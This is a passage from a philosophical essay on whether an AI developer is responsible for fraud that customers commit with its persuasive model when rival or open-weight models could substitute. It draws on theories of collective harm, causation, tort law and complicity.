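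This is a good defence of a release whose main misuse is mass political posting, but a much weaker one for the example release, because fraud is probably not saturated.

Suppose q is 0.5 for fraud, which still favors the developer. The expected harm is then 6,000 frauds costing $12 million, twice what honest users gain. Counting only money also understates the harm relative to the benefit, since losing $2,000 may hurt a pensioner more than $2,000 worth of convenience helps the hundreds of users who share it. If the developer could release the model's other improvements without the extra persuasiveness, it should count only the benefits of the persuasiveness itself, which may be far less than $6 million.

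On these figures, the developer shouldn't release the model without restrictions. Releasing it with identity checks might be justified. If the checks prevented 60% of the extra frauds, as in the earlier example, victims would lose $4.8 million. The release would then do more good than harm as long as the checks reduced honest users' $6 million benefit by less than a fifth.

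## Harm done together when no single release matters

If a release changes nothing, an estimate of its expected harm can't count against it. Suppose a fraudster could cheat the same pensioner equally well with the open-weight model or another company's model. Once one model is out, releasing the other doesn't leave the pensioner worse off, but the pensioner keeps the money only if both companies hold back. Some philosophers argue that each company can still act wrongly in such a case, because of what the two do together.

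In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He defends this view with the case of two gunmen, X and Y. Neither made a difference to the victim's death, but the victim would have lived if both had held their fire.

### Who belongs to the set

The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, even though Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. Parfit therefore limits the group to the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is just X and Y.

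This limit can exclude even the person who does the killing. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a stranger only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and X is the real murderer, since the man would have lived if X alone had acted differently.

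Under the same rule, both companies belong to the group if the open-weight company would release its model whatever the developer did. But if the open-weight company releases only because the developer has, the developer alone could have prevented the harm, so the rule excludes the open-weight company from the group. That exclusion seems right for someone saving a life, but not for a company protecting its market share.

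Parfit also noticed that there may be no single smallest group. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) gives a version of Parfit's case in which people cause harm. A hundred miners die if two or more people stand on a platform, and three people stand on it. Any two of them could have saved the miners by staying off, so three pairs tie for smallest.

The number of ties grows quickly. Suppose ten developers each release a persuasive model, and the public stops trusting genuine recordings once any four such models are in wide use. Seven of the ten would have had to withhold their models to prevent this. There are 120 possible groups of seven, and Parfit's rule gives no reason to pick one over another.

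Nefsky raises a more basic problem in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A developer can say that its release makes no difference and so doesn't belong to the group of releases that together do. A critic then has to explain why belonging to the group should matter morally when the release itself changes nothing, and redrawing the group to include the release doesn't explain that.

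On one proposal, people take part in a group harm simply by adding to its cause, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that this includes plainly useless contributions, like a quarter that buys nothing in a vending machine. The proposal's supporters also allow the group to be imaginary, so walking down a quiet street would count as taking part in the stampede that would happen if the whole city walked there at once.

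### Harm by a plurality

In *Bad Things*, Feit keeps the difference test for single acts but holds that several events can together harm someone whom none of them harms alone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, compare this to pearls that together form a circle, although no single pearl does. When groups tie, Feit merges them into one. In the platform case, the three pairs merge into a group of three. In the ten-developer case, the 120 groups of seven merge into a group of all ten, which is the answer most people would expect.

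Carlson and colleagues argue that merging leads to a contradiction, because nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall. Suppose someone with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured the headache without heartburn, but together they cure it and cause mild heartburn. Given that the person takes one pill, adding the other leaves them worse off, so on Feit's account the two pills together harm the person. But without either pill the headache would have continued, so the two together also benefit the person.

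Another of their objections applies directly to a rival that releases later. Suppose X shoots someone dead, and Y then fires into the body. Y would have killed the victim if X hadn't. On Feit's account, the two shots together harm the victim, even though the victim was already dead when Y fired. Now suppose a fraudster uses the developer's model to steal a pensioner's savings in February, and would otherwise have used the open-weight model to do it in April. On the same account, the two releases together harm the pensioner, even though the open-weight model did not exist when the money was stolen.

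Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, thinks the whole approach rests on a confusion. Petersson imagines a journal that rejects any paper if at least one of its two reviewers recommends rejection. In this case, both do. If *neither* had recommended rejection, the journal would have accepted the paper. But if they had *not both* recommended it, one still would have, because each would have done so whatever the other did, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. So the pair of recommendations makes no difference either. The ten developers could make the same argument, since nine of them would still have released if they had not all done so.

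The relevant comparison depends on who is deciding. A regulator that can stop all ten releases would compare them with no releases at all, in which case people would still trust recordings. One developer acting alone can't bring that about. Petersson's argument is therefore a stronger defense of a single developer than of the industry.

In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) called his earlier appeal to sets of acts a mistake and argued that people deciding what to do need only consider the expected effects of their own acts. By this standard, nearly every real shooting like the gunmen's would still be wrong, since neither gunman can be sure that the other will fire and hit. But a release would not be wrong by this standard if the developer were certain of full replacement.

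### Causes that make no difference

Lawyers and philosophers also use the NESS test of causation, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that outcome. The test doesn't depend on what would have happened without the act.

1. Take one developer and any three of the others. Their four releases are enough to destroy trust in recordings.
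2. Remove the developer from this set. The three remaining releases are not enough.
3. The developer's release was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause.
4. The same reasoning applies to each of the other nine.

Each developer belongs to 84 such sets of four. The six releases outside a set don't affect the result, so no developer can use the extra supply as an excuse. Astaire is still not responsible, because his dancing isn't a necessary part of any sufficient set.

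The test usually, but not always, excludes trivial contributors too. Suppose each of the ten models has ten million users, and trust collapses when such models have 40 million users in total. A hobbyist's model with 1,000 users is not a cause, since three large models plus the hobbyist's fall short and four large models reach 40 million without it. But if one of the large models has only 9,999,000 users, that model, three other large models and the hobbyist's add up to exactly 40 million, so the hobbyist's model counts as a cause even though its own user count hasn't changed.

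In *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, Tiefensee uses a related account of causation to argue that individuals can be responsible for outcomes that others would have caused anyway. Katz similarly argues that a purchase helps cause a company's wrongdoing even when other purchases are far more than enough to cause it.

*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) accepts that every vote for a winning party helps cause its victory, but doubts that a vote the party didn't need earns its voter any moral credit. If that doubt is justified, a developer may deserve no blame for a harm that would have happened without its release.

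Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, take this doubt seriously but point out a difficulty with it. They imagine that 51 people shovel garden waste into a lake until it floods an island and drowns a man called Robinson. Fewer people would have been enough to cause the flood, so one of them, Tom, makes no difference. Now suppose Robinson has not yet drowned, and someone could save him by imposing a heavy burden on the people who shovelled. It seems fair to demand much more of Tom than of a bystander. A sceptic who thinks Tom had no reason to stop must either deny this or explain it in some other way. By the same reasoning, a government could fairly charge AI developers more than bakeries for a fund to compensate fraud victims.

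In another version of the story, Tom adds his waste after Robinson has already drowned. Barry and Øverland see little reason for him to refrain, because nothing connects his act to the death. A release under flat response is like this late waste, whereas under replacement the developer's model still does the harm. Accounts of joint harm can therefore offer a reply to a developer who points to replacement, but not to one who can show that nobody responds.

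### Helping without making a difference

*Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016) qualifies the idea that an act can help without making a difference, holding that not every causal contribution helps. In its main example, which comes from Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to ten thousand others suffering from thirst in a desert. One pint gives each sufferer one extra drop, too little to notice, but all the pints together relieve their thirst.

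In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo sets out Nefsky's view that an act is superfluous unless, when the person acts, the outcome could occur and could also fail to occur at least partly because too few people acted that way. Nefsky gives the example of a driver who puts extra money in a parking meter to cover the evening, when parking is free. The money plays a causal role if a police officer looks at the meter and writes no ticket, but a lack of money could never have led to a ticket.

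Nefsky's second condition may not hold under full saturation. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, describes passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. Whether or not they know it, infallible pumps will start just in time to save the ship. The bailing may be what keeps the ship afloat, but each bucket is superfluous because the ship was certain to be saved anyway. An open-weight model that is certain to arrive and do the same harm is like those pumps. Under the NESS test, the developer would still be a cause of the harm, but under Nefsky's account it would have no reason to refuse to release its model.

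Whether the harm is guaranteed can depend on the type of release. Refusing to release a model could help prevent the collapse of trust only if the six other developers might also hold back. If four of them already have open-weight models in wide use, it's too late, but if those models are closed, their owners could still withdraw them. A developer also shouldn't treat an outcome as inevitable by describing it too loosely. Some online fraud will certainly happen next year, but the number of victims isn't settled yet.

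Fanciullo doubts that helping gives people any reason to act. Suppose that one machine replaces the 9,999 other people and will pour either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding a pint then seems pointless, though the chance of success is the same. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so too few *acts* can't be the reason the thirst continues. But then the same would be true of 9,999 separate machines with a pint each. It would be strange if someone had a good reason to contribute alongside people but none alongside equally reliable machines.

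Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by Nefsky's own standards, one of which is that the reason to help should not be easy to outweigh. If a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the harm gave the developer as strong a reason to refuse to release as an even chance, almost any release would be wrong. If the reason weakens along with the chance, the account starts to resemble a calculation of expected harm.

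An idea from the philosophers Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg can explain why another release matters even when manipulation is already plentiful. They propose, roughly, that people have reason to make good outcomes more secure, meaning that more would have to change before the outcome failed to occur. The idea extends naturally to making bad outcomes less secure. If nine persuasive models are in use and six developers would have to withdraw before trust could recover, a tenth release raises that number to seven. It makes the harm more secure even if the other nine models are certain to stay in use.

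This is useful to a regulator, who would rather negotiate with six companies than seven. It's harder to see why it should matter to the victims if there was never any chance that even six would withdraw, since someone who loses a pension to fraud suffers the same loss however hard the fraud was to prevent.

### Dividing a joint harm

Even if all ten developers share responsibility, someone may have to decide how much of the harm to assign to each. One method is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what each contributor adds when it joins the others, over every possible order of joining. With ten developers and a threshold of four, a developer adds the whole harm if it joins fourth and nothing otherwise. It joins fourth in a tenth of the orders, so its share is 10%. Its marginal harm is zero, because the other nine releases are enough to cause the harm.

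When contributors are unequal, the Shapley value also differs from an equal share. In the earlier fraud figures, the models now on sale add 300,000 victims a year, the developer's model alone would add 250,000, and together they would add 320,000. If the models now on sale count as one contributor, the developer's model adds 250,000 victims if released first and 20,000 if released second, so the developer's Shapley value is the average, 135,000.

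| Contributor | Marginal harm (victims) | Equal share (victims) | Shapley value (victims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 20,000 | 160,000 | 135,000 |
| Models now on sale | 70,000 | 160,000 | 185,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |

The marginal figures leave out 230,000 victims, who would get no compensation if a court held each contributor liable only for its marginal harm. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, a work of law and economics, argues for the Shapley value over the NESS test, partly because the Shapley value satisfies a set of desirable rules for dividing liability.

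However, the Shapley value depends on how one counts the contributors. If an eleventh developer joins the ten, each share falls from 10% to about 9%, although nobody has behaved any better. The developer's 135,000 could also change if the models now on sale were counted as several companies instead of one.

Shares are also a poor guide to what anyone should do. In one of Parfit's examples, four people are enough to work a lift that will save a hundred trapped miners, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. Joining would earn the fifth person a one-fifth share of the rescue, worth 20 lives, which seems better than saving ten. But the miners will survive anyway, so joining would save no more of them and would leave the other ten people to die. The Shapley value of joining is also 20 lives, so using it to decide would lead to the same mistake.

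Barry and Øverland make a similar point about an estimate that the average American's emissions will cause the death or suffering of two future people. The estimate comes from dividing a total, so it doesn't show that two people would be spared if one American stopped emitting. Likewise, a developer's share of 135,000 victims doesn't mean that withholding its model would save 135,000 people. The figure is a reasonable starting point for a compensation fund, but it would mislead a developer deciding whether to release a model.

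### Several sufficient causes in court

Williams and colleagues use their example of the five asbestos mines to warn that AI companies might be liable for harm that rivals would have caused anyway. They suggest this could happen when several models contribute to harming one person, for instance by producing sexual images of that person without consent. A company that recognises a danger and then weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But they say a full legal analysis is beyond their scope, and the law is less uniform than the example suggests.

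Real asbestos cases often involve uncertainty about which exposure caused the disease, rather than several exposures each known to have been enough to cause it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust under several employers, and nobody could prove whose dust had caused their cancer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk.

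American law deals with overdetermination more directly. If two hunters carelessly shoot the same person at once, and either shot would have destroyed the victim's eye, each hunter is liable even though the other's shot was enough. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, extends this to acts that are sufficient only in combination. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain and it goes over. Any two of them would have been enough to push it, and all three count as causes. The case of the ten developers has the same structure. A separate rule in the Restatement exempts people whose contribution to the combined harm was trivial, which would protect the hobbyist.

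Courts don't always follow this reasoning. Barry and Øverland cite legal research on cases where the law excuses people who overdetermine a harm, such as when a natural event would have caused the same harm on its own. Damages may also be lower when one act causes harm that another would otherwise have caused. A developer might therefore owe less for a fraud that another model would soon have made possible.

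The rules on sufficient causes take away the developer's excuse that someone else would have done it, but causation is only part of a legal claim. A victim would have to show that the developer was careless. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in an American torts casebook, explains that courts also ask about proximate cause, a normative question that can limit liability for harm a defendant did in fact cause. On that question, the developer could argue that the fraudster's crime makes its own part too remote.

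### Leaving it to the group or the state

Someone who finds all these accounts unconvincing can accept that no individual developer acts wrongly and place the responsibility elsewhere. Venkatesh compares this to the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that improved conditions for its workers would lose orders to a harsher rival, and the same harm would continue. Venkatesh suggests that such problems may need a political and collective solution.

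It's not obvious, though, that a collection of competitors can have duties. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman, 2024), Vuko Andrić distinguishes structured groups, such as companies, from unstructured ones, such as consumers. A company has procedures for making decisions, so it can decide to stop. The ten developers can't decide to stop as a group until they set up a way of deciding together. Parfit raises a further difficulty in his draft, where he holds that blame attaches only to individuals. If every developer is blameless, nobody is left to blame for what they do together.

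Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, avoids this gap by giving people who contribute to a serious collective harm a duty to work towards the missing institutions, which should be able to prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. If the harm is imminent and the institutions will take too long, contributors also have a duty of restraint, provided that restraint could help prevent the harm. Kahn bases this second duty on Nefsky's account, partly because a workable principle has to protect victims even when many people ignore it.

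On Kahn's view, the developer can do more than point to its rivals. It could support a law that requires fraud checks from every company that sells access to a persuasive model, and run those checks at its own expense in the meantime. A developer that lobbies against such a law can't fairly excuse itself by saying that only governments can solve the problem.

### The example release

The release by itself probably adds fraud victims in the first three months, so the accounts of joint harm matter mainly after the open-weight model arrives.

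Suppose a fraudster uses the developer's model to cheat someone, and would otherwise have used the open-weight model. Under the NESS test, the developer's model is a cause of the loss because it wrote the messages that persuaded the victim. On Parfit's original principle, the two companies do wrong together. On Nefsky's account, refusing to serve the fraudster is superfluous only if the switch to the open-weight model is certain to succeed. The developer can rarely be that sure, because many fraudsters may not know about the open-weight model or be able to run it.

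Mass political posting is different because, if people really ignore additional posts, there is no harm for the developer to share responsibility for. A critic would then have to object to the attempted manipulation itself.

The argument from joint harm is weaker than the argument from expected harm, because it depends on disputed claims about causation and groups, and Parfit abandoned his version. It also provides no estimate of harm to weigh against the benefit to honest users, so it can't rule out the release. But it gives the developer a reason to keep its identity and fraud checks after the open-weight model is out, when a calculation of marginal harm might suggest dropping them. The checks are a small burden to accept to avoid supplying fraudsters, even if some of them find another supplier.

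## Complicity in what users do with a released model

When a customer uses the developer's model to cheat a pensioner, the customer commits the fraud and the developer supplies a means of committing it. Complicity is wrongful involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. It concerns the developer's relation to its own customer, whereas accounts of joint harm concern what the developer does together with other AI companies. Another company's open-weight model excuses the developer only if it changes the developer's relation to its customer.

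### Taking part in what a group does

*Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of *Complicity* (Kutz, 2000), starts from a gap in ordinary thinking about responsibility. If people are responsible only for the effects they produce themselves, nobody is responsible for a harm that a large group causes but no single member makes a difference to.

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of a talk Kutz gave, puts the raid at 1,000 planes and 8,000 crew, and the deaths at about 35,000. Just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crew member could say that staying home would have saved nobody.

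Kutz answers with the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, and for what the group does "independently of the actual difference I make". Taking part requires what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's own part in something the group does together. If one friend buys cheese for a picnic and another buys wine, each made one purchase alone, but both can say "we had a picnic". Likewise, each member of a bomber crew can say "we burned Dresden".

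The developer and the fraudster have no such shared project, since the developer wants subscription fees and the fraudster wants the pensioner's savings. The developer is more like the shop that sold the cheese. Kutz discusses cases like this separately as facilitation, where one person helps another do wrong without intending to promote it. In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz accepts that the principle lacks its usual basis when people who contribute to a harm, such as polluters, don't intentionally participate in it. An ordinary sale to a fraudster therefore seems to fall outside the principle.

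A developer would still fall under the principle if it adapted its model for a covert political campaign, knowing what the client planned, because it would be doing part of the campaign's work. The principle also applies inside the company, because employees intentionally take part in what their employer does. In Kutz's example of a manufacturer that sells land mines, an engineer who designs control modules for the manufacturer is accountable for those sales, though less so than the vice-president in charge of them.

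*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) explains the difference by what each job requires. The vice-president can succeed only by treating the sale of mines as a goal worth achieving, whereas a shipping clerk only has to get packages out in good order. At the developer, an account manager whose bonus depends on a scam operation's spending resembles the vice-president, while an engineer who makes the model reply faster is closer to the clerk.

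Pauer-Studer objects that an account based on intentions is too easy to evade, since people accused of complicity tend to describe their own work favourably. Kutz anticipates this with the case of Miriam, a pacifist who researches a likely weapons technology in a laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, and who says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she can't plausibly separate the two in her mind. Pauer-Studer thinks some people can do this quite comfortably. On this view, a better test is whether the description fits the practice the person is engaged in. By that test, a developer could not coherently call its product a writing assistant while advertising how many strangers it can persuade to send money.

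Lawson's modified principle drops the requirement of a shared goal. Under it, anyone who knowingly contributes to a collective harm is complicit, including motorists who know that their emissions add to climate change. It would also cover the developer, which knows that some of its customers commit fraud. But it would cover phone companies and banks too, because they know the same about their customers. A principle this broad is of little use without a way to distinguish slight involvement from serious involvement.

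### Help that the wrongdoer did not need

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, rejects Kutz's idea that someone can be complicit without contributing causally. Gardner argues that accomplices make a difference to the world through what the main wrongdoer does. Someone who lends tools to a burglar is complicit if the tools help with the break-in, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools don't help, the lender has only attempted to assist.

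By this test, the developer contributes to a fraud when its model writes the messages that deceive the victim, even if another model could have written them, but not when a fraudster buys a subscription and then writes everything by hand. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, also argues that ordinary accounts of causation can handle the standard cases of criminal complicity, but not some others.

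To explain why unneeded help still matters, Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else would otherwise make the sale. The dealer makes one sale and prevents a competitor's, so the total stays the same. Gardner denies that the two simply cancel out, because each dealer has to answer for their own sales. The dealer can cite the competitor's sale as a justification only if they acted *in order to* prevent it, and arms dealers who use this defence clearly haven't.

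The developer's managers aren't releasing the model to keep fraudsters away from a more dangerous service, so on Gardner's view they can't justify the release by pointing to that service. If a developer did release for this reason, and reasonably expected to catch fraudsters whom the open-weight company could not, it might have a justification. The benefit to honest users could also justify the release if it was one of the developer's reasons.

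Gardner's condition about motives works better for judging managers than for judging releases. Suppose two companies release identical models with identical fraud checks, one to protect the public and the other to make money. People defrauded by the companies' customers are equally badly off in both cases. A regulator deciding whether to allow the releases would have little reason to treat them differently, even if the first company's managers deserve more respect.

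### Grading a supplier's involvement

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, agree with Gardner that complicity involves a causal contribution, but include contributions that are only potentially causal. Their minimum standard is that the person contributes voluntarily and knows or should know both that the act contributes and that what the other person is doing is wrong.

They criticise Kutz for failing to distinguish participating from contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. The developer likewise contributes to fraud without joining it, and this is enough to require a justification, though the developer may have a good one.

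How much blame it deserves depends on four things: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, gives the relation as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't responsible for doing so, so both terms are zero. A developer that doesn't want its customers' frauds to succeed has no shared purpose with them, but the first term can still be positive. The size of the contribution depends on several factors. The table applies these, along with the other three, to the example release.

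| Factor | What it measures | The example release |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the main wrong is | High for emptying a pensioner's account, lower for deceptive posts that nobody reads |
| Responsibility | Whether the supplier acts voluntarily and knows, or should know, what it is contributing to | High, since the developer knows that some customers will commit fraud, though not which ones |
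| Centrality | How likely it is that the wrong depends on the contribution | Moderate for three months, then low for fraudsters who can switch |
| Proximity | How few choices and chance events lie between the contribution and the wrong | High if the model talks to victims itself, lower if the fraudster edits and sends its drafts |
| Irreversibility | Whether the contribution locks in what follows | Fairly low, because the developer can close accounts or withdraw the model |
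| Planning role | Whether the supplier helps make the wrongdoer's plan | None for the company, unless it adapts the model to a client's scheme |
| Shared purpose | Whether the supplier wants the wrong to succeed | None, although it earns fees for as long as the fraudster keeps paying |

Lepora and Goodin's 2017 précis of the book also mentions how frequent the contribution is. The developer's model helps the fraudster in every conversation, whereas a shop that sells a burglar a crowbar contributes once.

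### Where other suppliers count

In this account, the availability of other suppliers matters mainly through its effect on centrality. To define centrality, Lepora and Goodin list the ways a wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the contribution is necessary.

Suppose that, of every 100 frauds that succeed with the developer's model in the first three months, 80 would also have succeeded with an older model. The other 20 depend on the extra persuasiveness, so the centrality of the developer's contribution to any one fraud is 0.2. Suppose also that, once the open-weight model arrives, nine in ten of the fraudsters who need that persuasiveness could switch to it. Then only two frauds in 100 depend on the developer, and centrality falls to 0.02.

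Other suppliers reduce the developer's contribution here by nine-tenths but don't eliminate it. Lepora and Goodin likewise count the contribution of a back-up assassin, who fires in case the first assassin's gun jams. They call the back-up's shot "potentially essential", even if the first shot turns out to have killed the victim. They judge contributions by what people could reasonably expect when they acted, so a developer isn't cleared if it later learns that a particular fraudster had a second model ready.

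The excuse is complete only if the contribution could not matter in any realistic course of events. Lepora and Goodin hold that an act that never makes a difference isn't complicity, though it may be wrong for another reason. To rely on this, a developer would have to be sure that every fraudster it served could and would have switched to another tool without losing a single victim. Gardner would still ask such a developer to justify itself, because its model wrote the messages.

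Multiplying centrality by the number of frauds gives the number that depend on the developer, which is close to what an estimate of expected marginal harm measures. On this factor, the graded account mostly restates the expected-harm argument in terms of blame. The other factors add something new, because two suppliers whose releases cause the same number of extra frauds can deserve different amounts of blame if one knew more, planned more or could have stopped sooner.

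The account also applies to some cases of flat response. If a customer uses the model to write a thousand deceptive political posts and nobody believes them, no voter is harmed, so under accounts of joint harm the developer has no harm to share in. But if attempting to deceive people is itself wrong, the model has contributed to that wrong, and the developer is complicit in it, though the wrong is fairly minor.

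### George and the weapons job

George, the chemist who must decide whether to take a weapons job that a more eager scientist would otherwise fill, comes from Bernard Williams's part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Williams also gives George poor health, small children, and a wife who has to work to support the family. The older chemist who can get him the job admits that he is offering it partly because the rival's zeal alarms him.

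Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce, implies that George should accept the job. Bernard Williams traces this to a doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that someone who knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome is responsible for that outcome. The doctrine leaves out the idea that people are specially responsible for their own actions, rather than for other people's. If George refuses and the other chemist develops a new weapon, George has failed to prevent a weapon that someone else made. If he accepts, he develops weapons himself, even if he develops fewer than the other chemist would.

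The same division applies to the developer. If it releases its model, it has supplied any fraudsters among its customers, even if the total number of victims is the same as it would have been without the release. It has not supplied fraudsters who use an open-weight model because it held its own back, even if a release might have drawn them to a safer service.

This doesn't settle what either of them should do. In Bernard Williams's other example, Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks George would be wrong to take the job, but that Jim should probably shoot. Responsibility for one's own part is therefore a reason against acting, but saving enough lives can outweigh it.

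Part of the argument about George doesn't transfer to a company. Bernard Williams bases it on integrity. George's opposition to chemical and biological weapons may be one of the commitments his life is about, and Williams thinks it would be absurd to demand that he drop it because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. A company can have a policy against fraud, but it doesn't have a life that the policy could be central to. One of its engineers could have such a commitment, though, and might resign for George's reasons.

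The division between one's own acts and other people's doesn't need this support. Gardner leans towards the view that everyone should care about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them. But if someone makes a promise, other people can only help them keep it. In the same way, only the person who did something wrong can owe a justification for it. George could justify taking the job if he took it to slow the research down, but not if he took it for the salary and only afterwards thought of his zealous rival.

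### The clean-hands objection

If a pensioner will lose the same savings whichever model a fraudster uses, a developer's refusal to supply the model doesn't help the pensioner. It only lets the developer say that it wasn't involved. Gardner models this attitude on Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, "but not through me". A critic would say that someone with this attitude cares more about their own moral purity than about victims.

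Bernard Williams considers the charge that Jim would be self-indulgently squeamish if he refused to shoot one innocent person to save nineteen others. The charge treats Jim's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, which matters little beside nineteen lives. But his reluctance may express a judgement that shooting an innocent person is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that this judgement is mistaken. People who make the charge are only asking Jim to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, which adds nothing if he already does.

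This reply answers an insult to the person who refuses, but it does nothing for the pensioner. A better reply starts from what a supplier owes people after the harm. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that the Dresden bomber crews owed regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny that someone at home in Iowa did not, even if no crew member was guilty of homicide. A company's duties can be more practical. If its model wrote the messages that deceived the pensioner, it has a particular reason to hand over records that could help trace the money and to give up the fees the fraudster paid. These duties matter to the victim, and they fall on the company that supplied the fraudster rather than on another company that might have done so.

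When replacement is complete, the objection still has force against refusing to release at all. Lepora and Goodin accept much of it when they discuss the camps in Zaire that sheltered Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Aid agencies knew that the forces responsible for the genocide controlled the camps, diverted supplies and used the refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin consider the agencies complicit in this abuse, but think it was worth it to provide medical help during a cholera epidemic that killed more than 80,000 people in ten days. They also think the agencies didn't have to refuse complicity to preserve their own integrity.

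But the agencies could choose how to help. The UN refugee agency let the militias' leaders draw up the lists of people who would receive food, which made stealing the food easy. Similarly, the benefit to honest users may justify releasing a persuasive model without justifying every way of releasing it.

### Recent work on AI developers

Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies these accounts of complicity to companies that release AI models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns AI that attacks computer systems, instead uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility. Under this idea, everyone causally relevant to an outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. The paper also considers whether toolmakers could foresee the consequences and had the power to prevent them. Without such limits,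 a company that made the chips used in a fraud would by default be as responsible for it as the fraudster.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a common law rule under which someone who assists a planned crime generally becomes liable only if the crime goes ahead, although encouraging the criminal can be enough by itself. Lepora and Goodin's moral test doesn't require the crime to happen, so a developer that knowingly sells a fraud ring access to its model is already open to blame, even if the police arrest the ring the next morning.

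*Complicity* also appears in writing about military AI. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that an engineer at a company whose algorithm selects targets has a personal responsibility to resist or blow the whistle if the system facilitates genocide. Much like the engineer in Kutz's land-mine company, that engineer knows who the customer is and what it does with the product. A developer with millions of anonymous customers is further removed from what they do with its model, and how far depends partly on how it releases the model.

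### How the form of release changes the developer's part

A developer that keeps its model behind an interface can train it to refuse some requests and can watch for fraud that gets through. In experiments, such training changed how much a model promoted falsehoods. The developer still contributes to the frauds it misses, but it contributes less than if it had released the model and can stop at any time, so it deserves less blame on Lepora and Goodin's account.

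Monitoring also lets the developer learn about particular cases of misuse. Suppose its system flags an account that has sent 4,000 people fake messages from their bank. Before the flag, the developer knew only that some of its customers were fraudsters. If it now leaves the account open, it is knowingly helping a particular fraudster.

Releasing the model behind an interface without monitoring its use is a poor way for a company to avoid blame, because Lepora and Goodin treat culpable ignorance like knowledge. A company that could easily have discovered the 4,000 messages, and should have, can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about them. Leaving out the safeguards makes its position worse, because the model will then contribute more to the fraud.

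A company that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor users or cut them off. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that people who modify a model can make it more capable or compromise its safety features, and that the risks may be even greater when the weights are public. The company is less to blame for any particular fraud because more people's choices come between the release and the fraud, but it is more to blame because it can't take the model back.

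*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* considers a toolmaker whose tool runs on a language model that somebody later replaces or upgrades. The toolmaker may still have contributed to what follows, but there is less basis for blaming it. An open-weight company could say the same about people who alter its model. This defence is reasonable if nobody could have predicted the use, but much weaker if somebody was almost certain to publish a version without safeguards within a week. Lepora and Goodin discount distant contributions because they are less certain to lead to the wrong, and in that case there was little uncertainty. The company also chose to give up control of the model.

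In one respect, the open-weight company is less complicit than a developer that carelessly offers its model through an interface. The open-weight company contributes once, when it publishes the weights, whereas the other developer keeps serving fraudsters every day and could stop at any time.

Each company's choice also affects how central the other's contribution is. Once the open-weight model is available, fewer frauds depend on the developer. But if the developer and its closed rivals ban a fraud ring, the open-weight model may be the only one this persuasive that the ring can still use. In that case the ring's frauds depend on it, and its publisher can't argue that another supplier would have served the ring anyway.
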